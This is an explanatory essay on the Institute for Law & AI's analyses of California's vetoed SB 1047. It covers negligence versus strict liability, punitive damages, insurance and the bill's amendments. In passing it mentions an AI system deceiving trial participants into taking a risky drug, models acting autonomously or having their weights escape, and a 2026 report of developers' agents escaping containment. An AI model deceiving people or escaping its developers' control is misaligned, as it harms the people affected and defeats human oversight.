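# The Institute for Law and AI's legal analysis of California's SB 1047

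## The bill, the institute and the legal terms

California's Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophe. ("Frontier" is the industry's word for models at or near the limit of what AI can do.) State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in 2024 and both houses of the legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, so it never took effect. It left a legal debate over who should pay when an AI model causes a disaster and how a statute can identify the few models worth regulating. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, published work on both questions.

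### What the bill required

The bill's duties attached to "covered models", which in the final text meant, roughly, models whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", which it defined to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. Other harms of comparable gravity were included too. The final text, as copied in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would not have counted harm that came from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

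Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down promptly. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control. The definition did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, which matters for developers who release their models openly.

The bill also required the developer to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to state what protections the company would use, how it would test for dangerous capabilities, how the tests accounted for later modification of the model by others, and when the company would order a shutdown. The bill left most of the content to the company, but the protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. Senior staff were responsible for compliance. The public would get a redacted copy, and the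 Attorney General, the state's chief law officer, could ask for the full one.

Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance.

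Developers' duties under the bill continued after a model's release. From 2026 an independent auditor would examine each developer every year, and a senior officer would sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have 72 hours to report a "safety incident" to the Attorney General. The term covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a critical failure of its controls, and unauthorised use to cause critical harm. These events counted only if they demonstrably raised the risk of such harm.

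Other parts of the bill would have protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, created a Board of Frontier Models, and started planning for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

### From introduction to veto

Three advocacy groups co-sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The dates and votes below come from the legislature's log of actions, as reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

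| Date in 2024 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee approves it with amendments | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee approves it | 11–0 |
| 21 May | Senate passes it | 32–1 |
| 5 and 20 June, 3 July | Amendments enter the text in the Assembly | |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee approves it with further amendments | 11–3 |
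| 19 and 22 August | The committee's changes, then a last round, enter the text | |
| 28 August | Assembly passes it | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate accepts the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |
| 9 September | The bill goes to the governor | |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it | |

The Assembly voted 48–16 for the bill, according to the roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). Some published accounts wrongly give the vote as 41–9 or 45–11. In the Senate, the number of senators opposed rose from one in the May vote to nine in the August vote.

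Readers of commentary on SB 1047 need to check which version of the bill it discusses. The spring text set up a Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would receive developers' certifications and issue guidance. It also let a developer avoid most of the duties by determining, before training, that it could reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities in its model. The final bill had neither provision. The successive official digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that the August amendments deleted the division, sent reports to the Attorney General instead, and replaced a certification under penalty of perjury with a plain statement of compliance. The same amendments changed the standard of care from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care".

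### Negligence, strict liability and the remedies

Most of the dispute over liability depends on a few terms from tort law, the body of law under which people sue those who have injured them. Blasting is the traditional example. Suppose a construction company blasting rock for a road cracks the foundation of a nearby house, and the repair will cost $80,000.

Under **negligence**, the homeowner has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the crack. Reasonable care is the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. For example, the crew might have failed to take it by using twice the explosive the job needed. If the crew surveyed the ground, sized the charge correctly and laid protective mats, and the foundation cracked anyway, the company owes nothing and the homeowner pays for the repair.

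California generally applies a negligence rule, under which its Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause by "want of ordinary care or skill". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March text, lists this provision as existing law. AI developers could therefore be sued for negligence before Wiener drafted the bill. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* defends SB 1047 by arguing that reasonable care was already the standard and that the bill largely spelled out what it meant for frontier models. The bill also left existing law in place, so an injured person could still have brought an ordinary suit.

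Under **strict liability**, a homeowner who shows that a company's blasting cracked the foundation can recover the $80,000 in damage, however careful the company was. American courts apply this rule to a short list of "abnormally dangerous" activities. Blasting meets the two conditions set by the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law: it carries a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it is not in common use.

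The choice of rule also affects how the company removes the rock. If drilling is a slower and more expensive alternative, a company liable only for negligence has no financial reason to consider it, because the neighbours bear the cost of any damage that remains once the blasting meets the standard of care. Strict liability makes the company pay for that damage, so it may switch to drilling, blast less, or look for a safer technique that no court has yet required. LawAI's first publication on the bill is mainly about whether frontier AI development should be subject to strict liability, as blasting is. SB 1047 did not impose strict liability, because the Attorney General could recover only if a developer had breached one of its duties under the bill.

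**Compensatory damages** cover the victim's loss, here the $80,000. **Punitive damages** are added to punish and deter. If the site manager knew that earlier blasts had cracked walls and hid the readings, a jury might add several times the cost of the repair. Simple carelessness would not be enough, because section 3294 of California's Civil Code requires clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice. The final text of SB 1047 allowed punitive damages by reference to that section, so the same standard presumably applied.

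A **civil penalty** is a fine that the state wins in civil court. If the blasting company ignores a law requiring it to warn the neighbours, the state can sue, and the homeowner receives none of the money. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for a later one. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could seek these penalties only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If a developer had only failed to publish its protocol, the more realistic remedy was an injunction, a court order to comply.

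Both kinds of damages work only if the defendant can pay. Suppose the blast breaks a dam and floods a town, causing $3 billion in damage, while the company has $10 million in assets and a $50 million insurance policy. The victims bear most of the loss under either kind of damages, and the company knows this when it decides how careful to be. A loss too large for the developer's assets and any available insurance is an *uninsurable risk*. Critical harms, which start at $500 million where the definition gives a figure, could easily be this large.

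### LawAI and its texts

LawAI began in 2020 as the Legal Priorities Project. According to the EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI*, the idea came from a student group at Harvard Law School devoted to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The project's early aim was legal research to reduce existential risk, which helps explain its interest in a bill about catastrophes. It now describes its purpose more broadly, as legal analysis that promotes "security, welfare, and the rule of law". LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 28 core staff, up from 20 a year earlier, working on US law and policy, EU law, and what it calls legal frontiers. LawAI also runs fellowships and advises governments, academics and companies. Its director is Christoph Winter, an assistant professor at the University of Cambridge, and Mackenzie Arnold leads the work on US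 law and policy.

LawAI's first text on the bill was republished from the legal publication Lawfare, which ran it on 8 May 2024. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024) argued that the bill was a good start and that developers should also be strictly liable. Gabriel Weil teaches tort law at Touro Law, the only post listed in his Lawfare author note. He wrote in the first person, two weeks before the Senate vote, about a version that still had the exemption for models without hazardous capabilities.

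Charlie Bullock, Suzanne Van Arsdale, Mackenzie Arnold, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter wrote the second text, *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, for researchers and policymakers generally. They start from the premise that the phrase has no self-evident meaning. If a law left it undefined, some companies would overcomply out of caution and others would break the rules by accident, and the public would bear some of the harm through litigation and weaker protection. SB 1047 defined "covered model" instead, but its drafters faced the same problem. A shorter LawAI explainer, *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, August 2024), covers federal law, though its date makes it easy to mistake for a commentary on the bill.

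The third group of texts came after the veto. Newsom had asked a working group for a framework for frontier AI policy, and it released a draft on 18 March 2025. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) responded on 8 April with three sets of comments, *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*. Weil and Arnold wrote about liability and insurance, Bullock and Arnold about whistleblowers, and Arnold and Sarah Bernardo about which models a law should cover.

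In their whistleblower comments on the draft report, Bullock and Arnold point out that California's Labor Code already protects employees who report lawbreaking, so a new statute adds little unless it also protects those who report a serious danger that breaks no law. SB 1047's final text did this by protecting employees who told the Attorney General about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the employer was complying with every law.

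LawAI assesses the 72-hour reporting rule more directly in *Balancing safety and privacy*, an essay on AI misuse. The essay credits the rule with creating a central store of incident data without forcing companies to monitor their users, but argues that a company obliged to report only what it finds may decide not to look. That seems a fair criticism of the rule alone, though SB 1047 also required testing before release and yearly audits, which would have made it harder for a developer to stay ignorant of its own model's dangers. These requirements would have done less to reveal misuse by customers, the essay's main concern. Incident reporting has since become more pressing. In August 2026, after several AI developers disclosed that their agents had escaped containment, Arnold told an event co-hosted by LawAI (2026) that voluntary reports were insufficient and asked for mandatory ones, with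 powers to investigate.

These writings do not establish a LawAI position on SB 1047. The 2025 comments carry a notice that the opinions are the authors' own and "do not reflect the views of the Institute for Law & AI". Weil's commentary has no such notice, but it is a signed opinion piece from another publication and so is weak evidence of the institute's views. The closest thing to an institutional view is "radical optionality", a strategy that Winter and Bullock set out in a later essay and that LawAI adopted as an emphasis for 2026. Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid overregulating AI in the short term while quickly building the institutions, information channels and legal powers they may need. Their strategy could be used to argue for SB 1047's reporting duties or against its ban on releasing risky models, and it does not establish which argument is stronger.

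## May 2024: the case for strict liability

In his May commentary, Weil called SB 1047's precautions reasonable, but objected that a developer who took them would owe nothing under the statute if its model still caused a disaster. He wanted strict liability, larger punitive damages and compulsory insurance, and has continued to argue for all three. A notice from Harvard College (2026) for a talk on the same proposals lists him as a non-resident senior fellow at LawAI.

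### Two ways to comply

Under the spring text, the developer of a covered model could claim a *limited duty exemption* if it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability, meaning one that would make a critical harm much easier to cause. The developer had to leave a margin for safety and allow for later modification. Under the 16 April version on FastDemocracy, a model could also qualify if it was less capable than another model that was already exempt or plainly harmless. The developer had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury.

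A developer that could not claim the exemption had to adopt the full safeguards before training. These resembled the duties in the final bill, but the developer also had to follow official guidance and industry best practice, and its safety and security protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm. After training, the developer had to test the model, which could still qualify for the exemption at that point.

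Weil objected to both routes because each would let a developer who was reasonable but wrong escape liability under the statute. Suppose a company tests a model carefully, finds nothing dangerous and claims the exemption. If someone discovers a year later that the model can plan an attack on a power grid, and uses it to carry one out, the company has probably not broken the law.

The April text was a little stricter than Weil's summary. A good-faith error counted as compliance only if the developer reported it within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it met the full requirements. That clause would rarely help a company after a disaster. The bill gave developers wider protection by describing an *unreasonable* exemption as one that overlooked "reasonably foreseeable" risks. A risk was foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or one of several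 expert bodies, had identified it by the time of release. If courts read that as a complete definition of foreseeability, a developer would keep its exemption even if the model posed a danger that nobody had yet identified. So Weil's objection holds, most strongly for new dangers.

Under the full safeguards, the Attorney General would have had to prove that the protocol did not give reasonable assurance. Weil expected this to be extraordinarily difficult when nobody had thought of a better safety strategy at the time.

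### Why Weil wanted more than precautions

Weil starts from the premise that nobody knows how to build highly reliable frontier AI systems. A statute can require only precautions that somebody has already thought of. A company could follow every federal standard and industry practice and still leave a serious risk, and under SB 1047 other people would bear the cost. Economists call such a cost a negative externality and expect companies to do too much of whatever creates it. Like the blasting company, a developer that has to pay for the harm has a reason to look for safer methods or delay a release.

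Ordinary negligence law would not give an AI company the same reason for caution as strict liability, as Weil explained in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview. When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth making or a smaller car would have been enough. An AI company's comparable decisions are whether to build a model at all and whether to wait six months for better ways of inspecting it. These decisions may matter more than any single precaution, but courts would rarely consider them in a negligence suit.

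Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, thinks courts could fix part of this problem without strict liability. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he proposes that when a model does something closely resembling a crime, the victim should be able to take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. This would help victims who cannot identify the precaution the company failed to take, but it would do less to address the decision to build the model.

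### Whether training a model is abnormally dangerous

Weil's legal basis was the Restatement's test for activities such as blasting, which requires that the activity be uncommon and carry a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care.

Training a model above the bill's compute threshold is plainly uncommon. Training and release create the risk, so they are the relevant activity, though a defendant might argue that it is the use of AI, which is widespread.

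The condition about risk is harder to meet. Weil argued that a system meets it if the system could plausibly cause $500 million of damage and nobody knows how to make it safe. This argument is persuasive for a model that acts destructively on its own even when its developer and user are careful. It is less persuasive for misuse, because someone who uses a model to make a nerve agent is not taking reasonable care. Most chemical, biological and cyber attacks of the kind the bill covered would involve misuse.

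The word "foreseeable" is also in some tension with Weil's complaint about the exemption, because he wanted developers to be liable even where nobody could prove that specific dangerous capabilities were foreseeable. A court could reply that the general danger of training such models is foreseeable even when the specific danger is not. But that argument gets weaker as the developer's grounds for thinking its model harmless get stronger.

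In any case, courts would probably be cautious about extending strict liability to frontier AI development. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung wrote in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), published the same month as Weil's commentary, that such development could conceivably qualify as abnormally dangerous, but that courts rarely add activities to that category. Courts also tend to refuse strict liability for a dangerous object once its maker has sold it or given up control. That would make it harder to sue over a model whose weights anyone can download than over one that runs on the developer's own servers. Weil told AXRP that he considered the extension modest, but did not expect courts to make it without a better understanding of AI risk.

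Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, also argues for strict liability, because AI's creators admit they do not know what it can do. The doctrine is less of an obstacle for a legislature than for a plaintiff, since California could have written strict liability into SB 1047 whether or not its courts would have reached the same result.

### Innovation, causation and misuse

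Weil considered the effect on innovation the strongest argument against strict liability. He replied that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a model that does more good than harm should still be profitable. This follows only if the developer receives most of the benefit. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model would bring society $5 billion in benefits and $2 billion in expected harm, and earn its developer $1 billion. Society would be $3 billion better off, but a developer who had to pay for the harm would expect to lose $1 billion and would not release the model. Van der Merwe and colleagues raise this problem and think it is worse under strict liability than under negligence.

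Weil (2024) answered them in August in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. If AI produces benefits that developers cannot capture, he argued, governments should subsidise those benefits directly, with grants or prizes, instead of letting companies impose risks on other people. He added that liability would mostly push developers towards safety measures that sacrifice few of the benefits. In the example, if $200 million of safety work cut the expected harm to $500 million, the developer could release the model and still make $300 million. That is a good answer where such measures exist, but it is hard to reconcile with the premise that nobody knows how to make these systems safe.

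Strict liability would also leave victims to prove causation. If a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Harm may also be hard to trace when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells it. Weil told AXRP that a victim could potentially sue all three, but that does not help the victim trace the harm. When victims cannot trace it, developers pay too little even under strict liability.

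Harm done by users is the hardest case. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a novice learns to hack into a crypto wallet and empty it. A completely general rule of strict liability would make the developer liable for the theft, and he thinks virtually all courts would refuse to impose that liability. Weil's rule was narrower. At minimum, he wanted strict liability for harm arising from the "inherently dangerous nature" of systems with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable behaviour. Good coding lessons would presumably fall outside that rule. It is less clear whether it would cover predictable, controllable help with a weapon, although SB 1047 was largely about that danger.

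### Penalties, punitive damages and insurance

Like the final bill, the spring text capped civil penalties at 10 percent of development costs for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, but it counted all costs except labour, while the final bill counted only computing costs. Weil objected that training costs are easy to calculate but may have little to do with risk. If two models each cost $200 million excluding labour, the cap for a first violation would be $20 million for both, even if only one of them could help to design a virus. He wanted a penalty based on a measure of risk.

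Weil welcomed the punitive damages clause that the Senate Judiciary Committee had added in April, because it allowed severe sanctions before a model had caused a catastrophe. But the clause did not specify when a court should award these damages or how large they should be. He proposed basing the amount on the *uninsurable* risk that the developer had created, even if that came to many times the victims' actual losses.

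This example illustrates the reasoning with figures that do not come from Weil. A developer can pay at most $10 billion, counting its assets and insurance. It releases a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm and a 1 in 100 chance of a near miss, a smaller accident that reveals the same danger.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $1 trillion ÷ 10,000 | $100 million |
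| Expected liability | $10 billion ÷ 10,000 | $1 million |
| Harm the developer can ignore | $100 million − $1 million | $99 million |
| Punitive damages needed after a near miss | $99 million × 100 | $9.9 billion |

Even under strict liability, this developer has a financial reason to spend only $1 million on removing a risk that costs society $100 million. The prospect of paying $9.9 billion after a near miss gives it a reason to spend the other $99 million. Weil's example of a near miss is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives people into taking a risky drug. They fall ill and sue, and the deception suggests that the system could have done something much worse.

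The method only just works in the illustration, because the award leaves the developer with $100 million to compensate the actual victims. If the chance of a near miss were 1 in 1,000, the necessary award would be $99 billion, which the developer could not pay. Weil concedes that his scheme works poorly if companies expect near misses to be rare, or if they can prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of a large one.

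In his August article, Weil calculates punitive damages without accounting for the chance of a near miss. He supposes that 100 trial participants each suffer $100,000 of harm and that the system carried a 0.2 percent risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. He would award $2 billion in punitive damages, which equals the whole expected harm. But the company pays only if the near miss happens. If the chance of that was 1 in 100, its expected payment at release was only $20 million. The formula in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* avoids this problem by dividing the plaintiff's loss by the compensable harm *expected* in advance. He then suggests estimating that expected harm from the harm the system has actually done, which would bring the problem back.

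Weil's remaining proposal was compulsory liability insurance, with more cover for models with more hazardous capabilities. This would increase the amount victims could collect, although he told AXRP that existing policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. A reckless developer would also have to persuade a more cautious insurer to cover a model before releasing it. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that insurers could price such large and uncertain risks. If no insurer offered cover, the requirement would amount to a ban for any developer that could not raise the money itself. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, adds that broad strict liability could make insurance against injury so much more expensive that the liability hurts the people it is supposed to protect.

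### Whether a court could award such a sum

A jury would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe that did not happen would have seemed to a reasonable developer before the model's release. Weil expects each side to call experts, who could use tests of the model's capabilities and tendencies. He argues that juries' estimates do not have to be accurate as long as they are not consistently too high or too low, because companies respond to the average award they expect.

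The award depends heavily on this estimate. If the risk in the illustration were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, the punitive damages would fall from $9.9 billion to $99 million, and AI experts' estimates differ by a factor of 100 or more. Trout (2024) predicts in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that awards would be ad hoc and highly variable, and suggests that companies might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. He proposes that developers instead pay the government a fee for each training run, based on regular surveys of experts.

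Weil replies that every safety policy depends on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. The comparison is partly fair, but a regulator can require a cheap precaution after concluding that the risk is more than trivial, while a jury has to put a dollar figure on the risk.

The legal obstacles are more definite. Existing doctrine requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, which Weil thinks victims of AI could seldom prove. Weil also acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that no precedent bases punitive damages on unrealised risks. A legislature could remove both obstacles by statute, but it could not change the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution, which limits how far punitive damages may exceed the victims' losses. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few punitive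 awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. If the near miss in the illustration caused $50 million of harm, punitive damages of $9.9 billion would be 198 times the compensation.

Weil told AXRP that a statute might address part of the constitutional concern by warning companies in advance what they could owe. SB 1047's punitive damages clause included no such warning. It also applied only to developers who had violated the bill, so a court could not have used it against the careful but mistaken company Weil was most concerned about.

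## Summer 2024: from reasonable assurance to reasonable care

Weil's commentary dealt with the spring text, but the bill kept changing afterward. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions, six of them from after the Senate's vote in May. The summer amendments relaxed the standard of care and made it harder for the state to fine a developer. They also removed a condition on injunctions, so the bill did not become weaker in every respect.

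### The exemption and the perjury clause

The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) kept the exemption but required the developer to provide reasonable assurance that its model lacked a hazardous capability, rather than to reasonably exclude one. Under the bill, reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for the committee's hearing, set out amendments that removed the exemption. Wiener accepted them, according to the hearing transcript on CalMatters.

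After that, every developer of a covered model owed the full set of duties, even one with good reason to think its model was harmless. This made the bill more expensive for such developers. But no developer could now avoid the duties by predicting, before training, what its model would be unable to do.

The perjury clause stayed in the bill until August. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, had complained in April that certifying safety findings would require a certainty that was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". The complaint was partly misplaced, because perjury means knowingly stating something false, so an honest mistake would not have been a crime. Still, a company's lawyers might well have hesitated to let an officer sign the certification.

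Under the final text, a senior officer would sign a statement that included an assessment of the risk that the safety protocol would not be enough, so the officer could admit uncertainty. Lying would still have been risky because, as Nathan Calvin noted in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, existing law on false documents filed with public agencies would apply. Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's co-sponsors.

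### What "reasonable care" changed

The change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care shifted the test from the developer's protocol to its conduct. Under the earlier wording, the protocol had to give grounds for confidence that the developer would avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Suppose a company runs every test known to the field, and experts agree that those tests cannot show whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon. The company would have struggled to argue that its protocol gave reasonable assurance, but it could argue that it met the later standard by doing everything a reasonable developer would do. Calvin defended the change on similar grounds, since models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm.

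The company might still have been unable to release the model. The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) separately banned release if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, in a clause that did not mention care. A court would probably have judged the risk by what the developer could have known at the time, as courts do in negligence cases. If so, the ban would rarely have applied to a careful developer, but the text left this unclear.

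The August amendments also told courts what to consider when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol;
- whether the protocol was worse than, similar to or better than those of developers of comparably powerful models;
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented and managed the risk of critical harm.

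These factors were "relevant but not conclusive". The June text included a similar list, but only as guidance for model jury instructions that the Frontier Model Division would draft and the state's Judicial Council could ignore.

Comparing a developer's protocol with those of its competitors would have exposed a company that lagged behind. The comparison would have been less useful against a danger that the whole industry neglected, because all the protocols would have looked about equally good. A court could still have found every developer careless, since no single factor was decisive.

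### What triggered each remedy

The final text let the Attorney General sue over any violation, but the available remedies depended on what had happened.

| Remedy | What the Attorney General needed to show |
|---|---|
| Injunction or declaration | A violation; the bill set no condition about harm |
| Civil penalty of up to 10 or 30 percent of computing costs | A violation, from 2026, that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety |
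| Compensatory damages | A violation and, in practice, a loss to compensate |
| Punitive damages | A violation and the oppression, fraud or malice that section 3294 requires |
| Smaller penalties for computing-cluster operators and auditors | Specified violations, with no condition about harm; at most $10 million for related violations |

If a developer skipped its annual audit and nothing went wrong, the Attorney General could ask a court to order the audit but could not seek a penalty. Even getting the order might require some argument because, as Calvin pointed out, California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

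Suppose the developer releases a model without the safeguards its protocol promised, and a thief uses the model to empty people's bank accounts. If the missing safeguards caused the theft, the Attorney General could seek both a penalty and damages. A single injury could be enough, and the loss would not have to reach the $500 million that the bill used to define a critical harm.

The June text had these conditions the other way round. It allowed a civil penalty for any violation from 2026, but allowed an injunction only after death, injury, property damage or theft, or in response to an imminent threat. Calvin said the sponsors narrowed the penalties to address concerns about "premature enforcement". The August text also no longer listed deletion and full shutdown of a model as remedies, although a court could still grant any other relief it considered appropriate.

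Several accounts of the amended bill blurred these distinctions. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog wrote that the Attorney General could now seek an injunction only after an event, but the final text has no such limit. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) gave the 10 and 30 percent penalties without mentioning harm. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger Zvi, was more accurate because it tied fines and damages to a breach followed by harm, though under the bill an imminent threat would also have justified a fine.

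The penalties were small compared with the disasters the bill was meant to prevent. For a model trained with $150 million of computing power, they would have been capped at $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one. The threshold for a critical harm was $500 million, about eleven times the higher cap. A careless developer would have faced a larger financial threat from compensatory damages, up to the amount it could pay.

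### Weil's objections and the final text

Neither Weil nor LawAI appears to have published a review of the August changes, but Weil's objections from the spring are specific enough to compare with the final text.

Weil had objected that a developer could rely on a reasonable but mistaken claim to an exemption. The legislature removed the exemption, but the new reasonable care standard would usually also have protected a developer who made a reasonable mistake.

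Weil had also doubted that the Attorney General could prove a protocol inadequate. Under the final text, the Attorney General would have had more evidence, including outside audits, test records and comparisons with competitors. This evidence could have helped show that a rival had already found a safer method, but it would not have helped in the case that worried Weil, where no developer had found one.

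The final text included only part of the guidance he had requested on punitive damages. It tied them to section 3294, a standard that would have excluded most careless developers, but it gave no guidance on the amount and did not mention uninsurable risk.

The bill also did not address his objection to tying penalties to training costs. The June switch to computing costs alone reduced the penalties but did not tie them more closely to risk. The final text included neither strict liability nor compulsory insurance.

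Weil did not discuss one provision that would have partly served his aim of making developers pay. It would have let a court hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to avoid liability unreasonably and this would prevent the state from recovering money. A developer could not have protected itself by putting a dangerous model in a subsidiary with no assets. The rule would not have helped with a loss larger than the whole group could pay.

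### Whether the bill created new liability

Supporters of the bill often argued that it added little to developers' existing liability. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, the scientist Gary Marcus wrote that Ramakrishnan had told him by phone that, on liability, the bill mostly clarified what was probably already the law but not widely known. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* and the Brookings article make the same case.

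They were right about the basic standard. But an ordinary negligence suit usually begins after someone is harmed, while SB 1047 would have let the state sue before any harm occurred and would have banned some releases. It would also have added penalties on top of compensation and voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation onto customers in exchange for access to the model.

Another new duty would have required developers to take reasonable care to ensure that people could reliably trace a model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, back to the model. This would have made ordinary lawsuits easier by helping victims prove causation, which would often be difficult. In practice, the duty might have mattered more than the wording of the standard.

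Critics were more concerned about other people modifying a developer's model. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, a newsletter article, objected that developers had to take reasonable care over versions of their models that other companies had fine-tuned (trained further on new data). The bill's text supports this reading, because its cybersecurity duty covered only the copies a developer controlled, while its general duty to prevent unreasonable risks had no such limit. A company that let anyone download its model would have had to consider what others might do with it.

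Under the final text, a developer would have been responsible for harm done by others only if its own creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled that harm. Calvin's example of excluded harm is an attack by someone who could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. A developer whose model saved the attacker years of work could have been liable if it had also breached a duty.

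The bill's definition of a modified copy also had an odd gap. Read literally, it covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude most modifications. This was probably a drafting mistake, and it would not have helped developers much, because their tests still had to account for any kind of later change. Ordinary negligence law can also hold a supplier liable for a stranger's foreseeable misuse, but less predictably, so the bill probably did more here than restate existing law.

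A different worry is that reasonable care could require unlimited spending when the possible loss is catastrophic. American courts often rely on a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which it is careless to omit a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the loss and L its size. If a precaution would remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the test requires it at any cost below $100 million. If the chance is 1 in 100, the figure rises to $10 billion, which might be more than the developer has.

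So the required spending does have a limit, unless a court treats the loss as infinite, as some people would treat human extinction. But the limit depends on a probability about which experts disagree enormously. Ordinary negligence law has the same problem, and the bill's factors might have eased it by giving courts firmer evidence, such as a company's test records and its competitors' protocols.

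### The April 2025 comments on liability

After the veto, Weil and colleagues returned to these questions in their comments on the draft report by Newsom's working group. Weil and Arnold, who wrote the part on liability, objected to a suggestion that insurance alone could make companies bear the cost of the risks they create. They replied that a company has no reason to insure against damages it does not expect to owe. They thought compulsory insurance would not solve the problem either, because without liability the policies would no longer reflect the risk.

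Weil and Arnold also opposed broad *safe harbours*, rules that would protect a company from tort suits if it followed certain practices. Under negligence law, a company can already use its testing and transparency as evidence of reasonable care, and a jury can decide how much weight to give it. A safe harbour would take that decision away from the jury and leave the company little reason to do anything the law had not listed. They considered this especially risky while nobody knows how large the dangers are or which precautions work.

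SB 1047 was consistent with that view. A good protocol would have counted in a developer's favour but would not have settled whether the developer had taken reasonable care, and a developer who complied with the bill could still have been sued for negligence.

The comments fit less well with the bill's treatment of contracts. Weil and Arnold wanted to let developers, users and intermediaries divide liability among themselves largely as they chose, except for harm to third parties, who have no chance to negotiate. SB 1047 would have voided contract terms that divided liability for violations of the bill, even between a developer and a large corporate customer. The practical difference might have been small, since critical harms would mostly fall on third parties.

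Weil and Arnold compared liability to a carbon price, which makes polluters pay for the damage they cause rather than just disclose it. They rejected a tax on AI risk because nobody can measure that risk in advance. This is hard to reconcile with Weil's earlier proposals, which relied on estimates of risk. A jury would at least make its estimate after an accident, but one accident may reveal little about the chance of a much larger one.

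### Reporting incidents

The final bill kept the 72-hour reporting rule but narrowed it. In June, the theft of a non-exempt model's weights or a critical failure of its controls counted as a safety incident whether or not it made critical harm more likely. Under the final text, it counted only if it demonstrably increased that risk. The 72 hours began when the developer learned of an incident, or learned enough to form a reasonable belief that one had occurred. A company could not have avoided reporting by ignoring the obvious conclusion from facts it had, but it could have done so by not collecting those facts. LawAI's essay on AI misuse raises this incentive problem.

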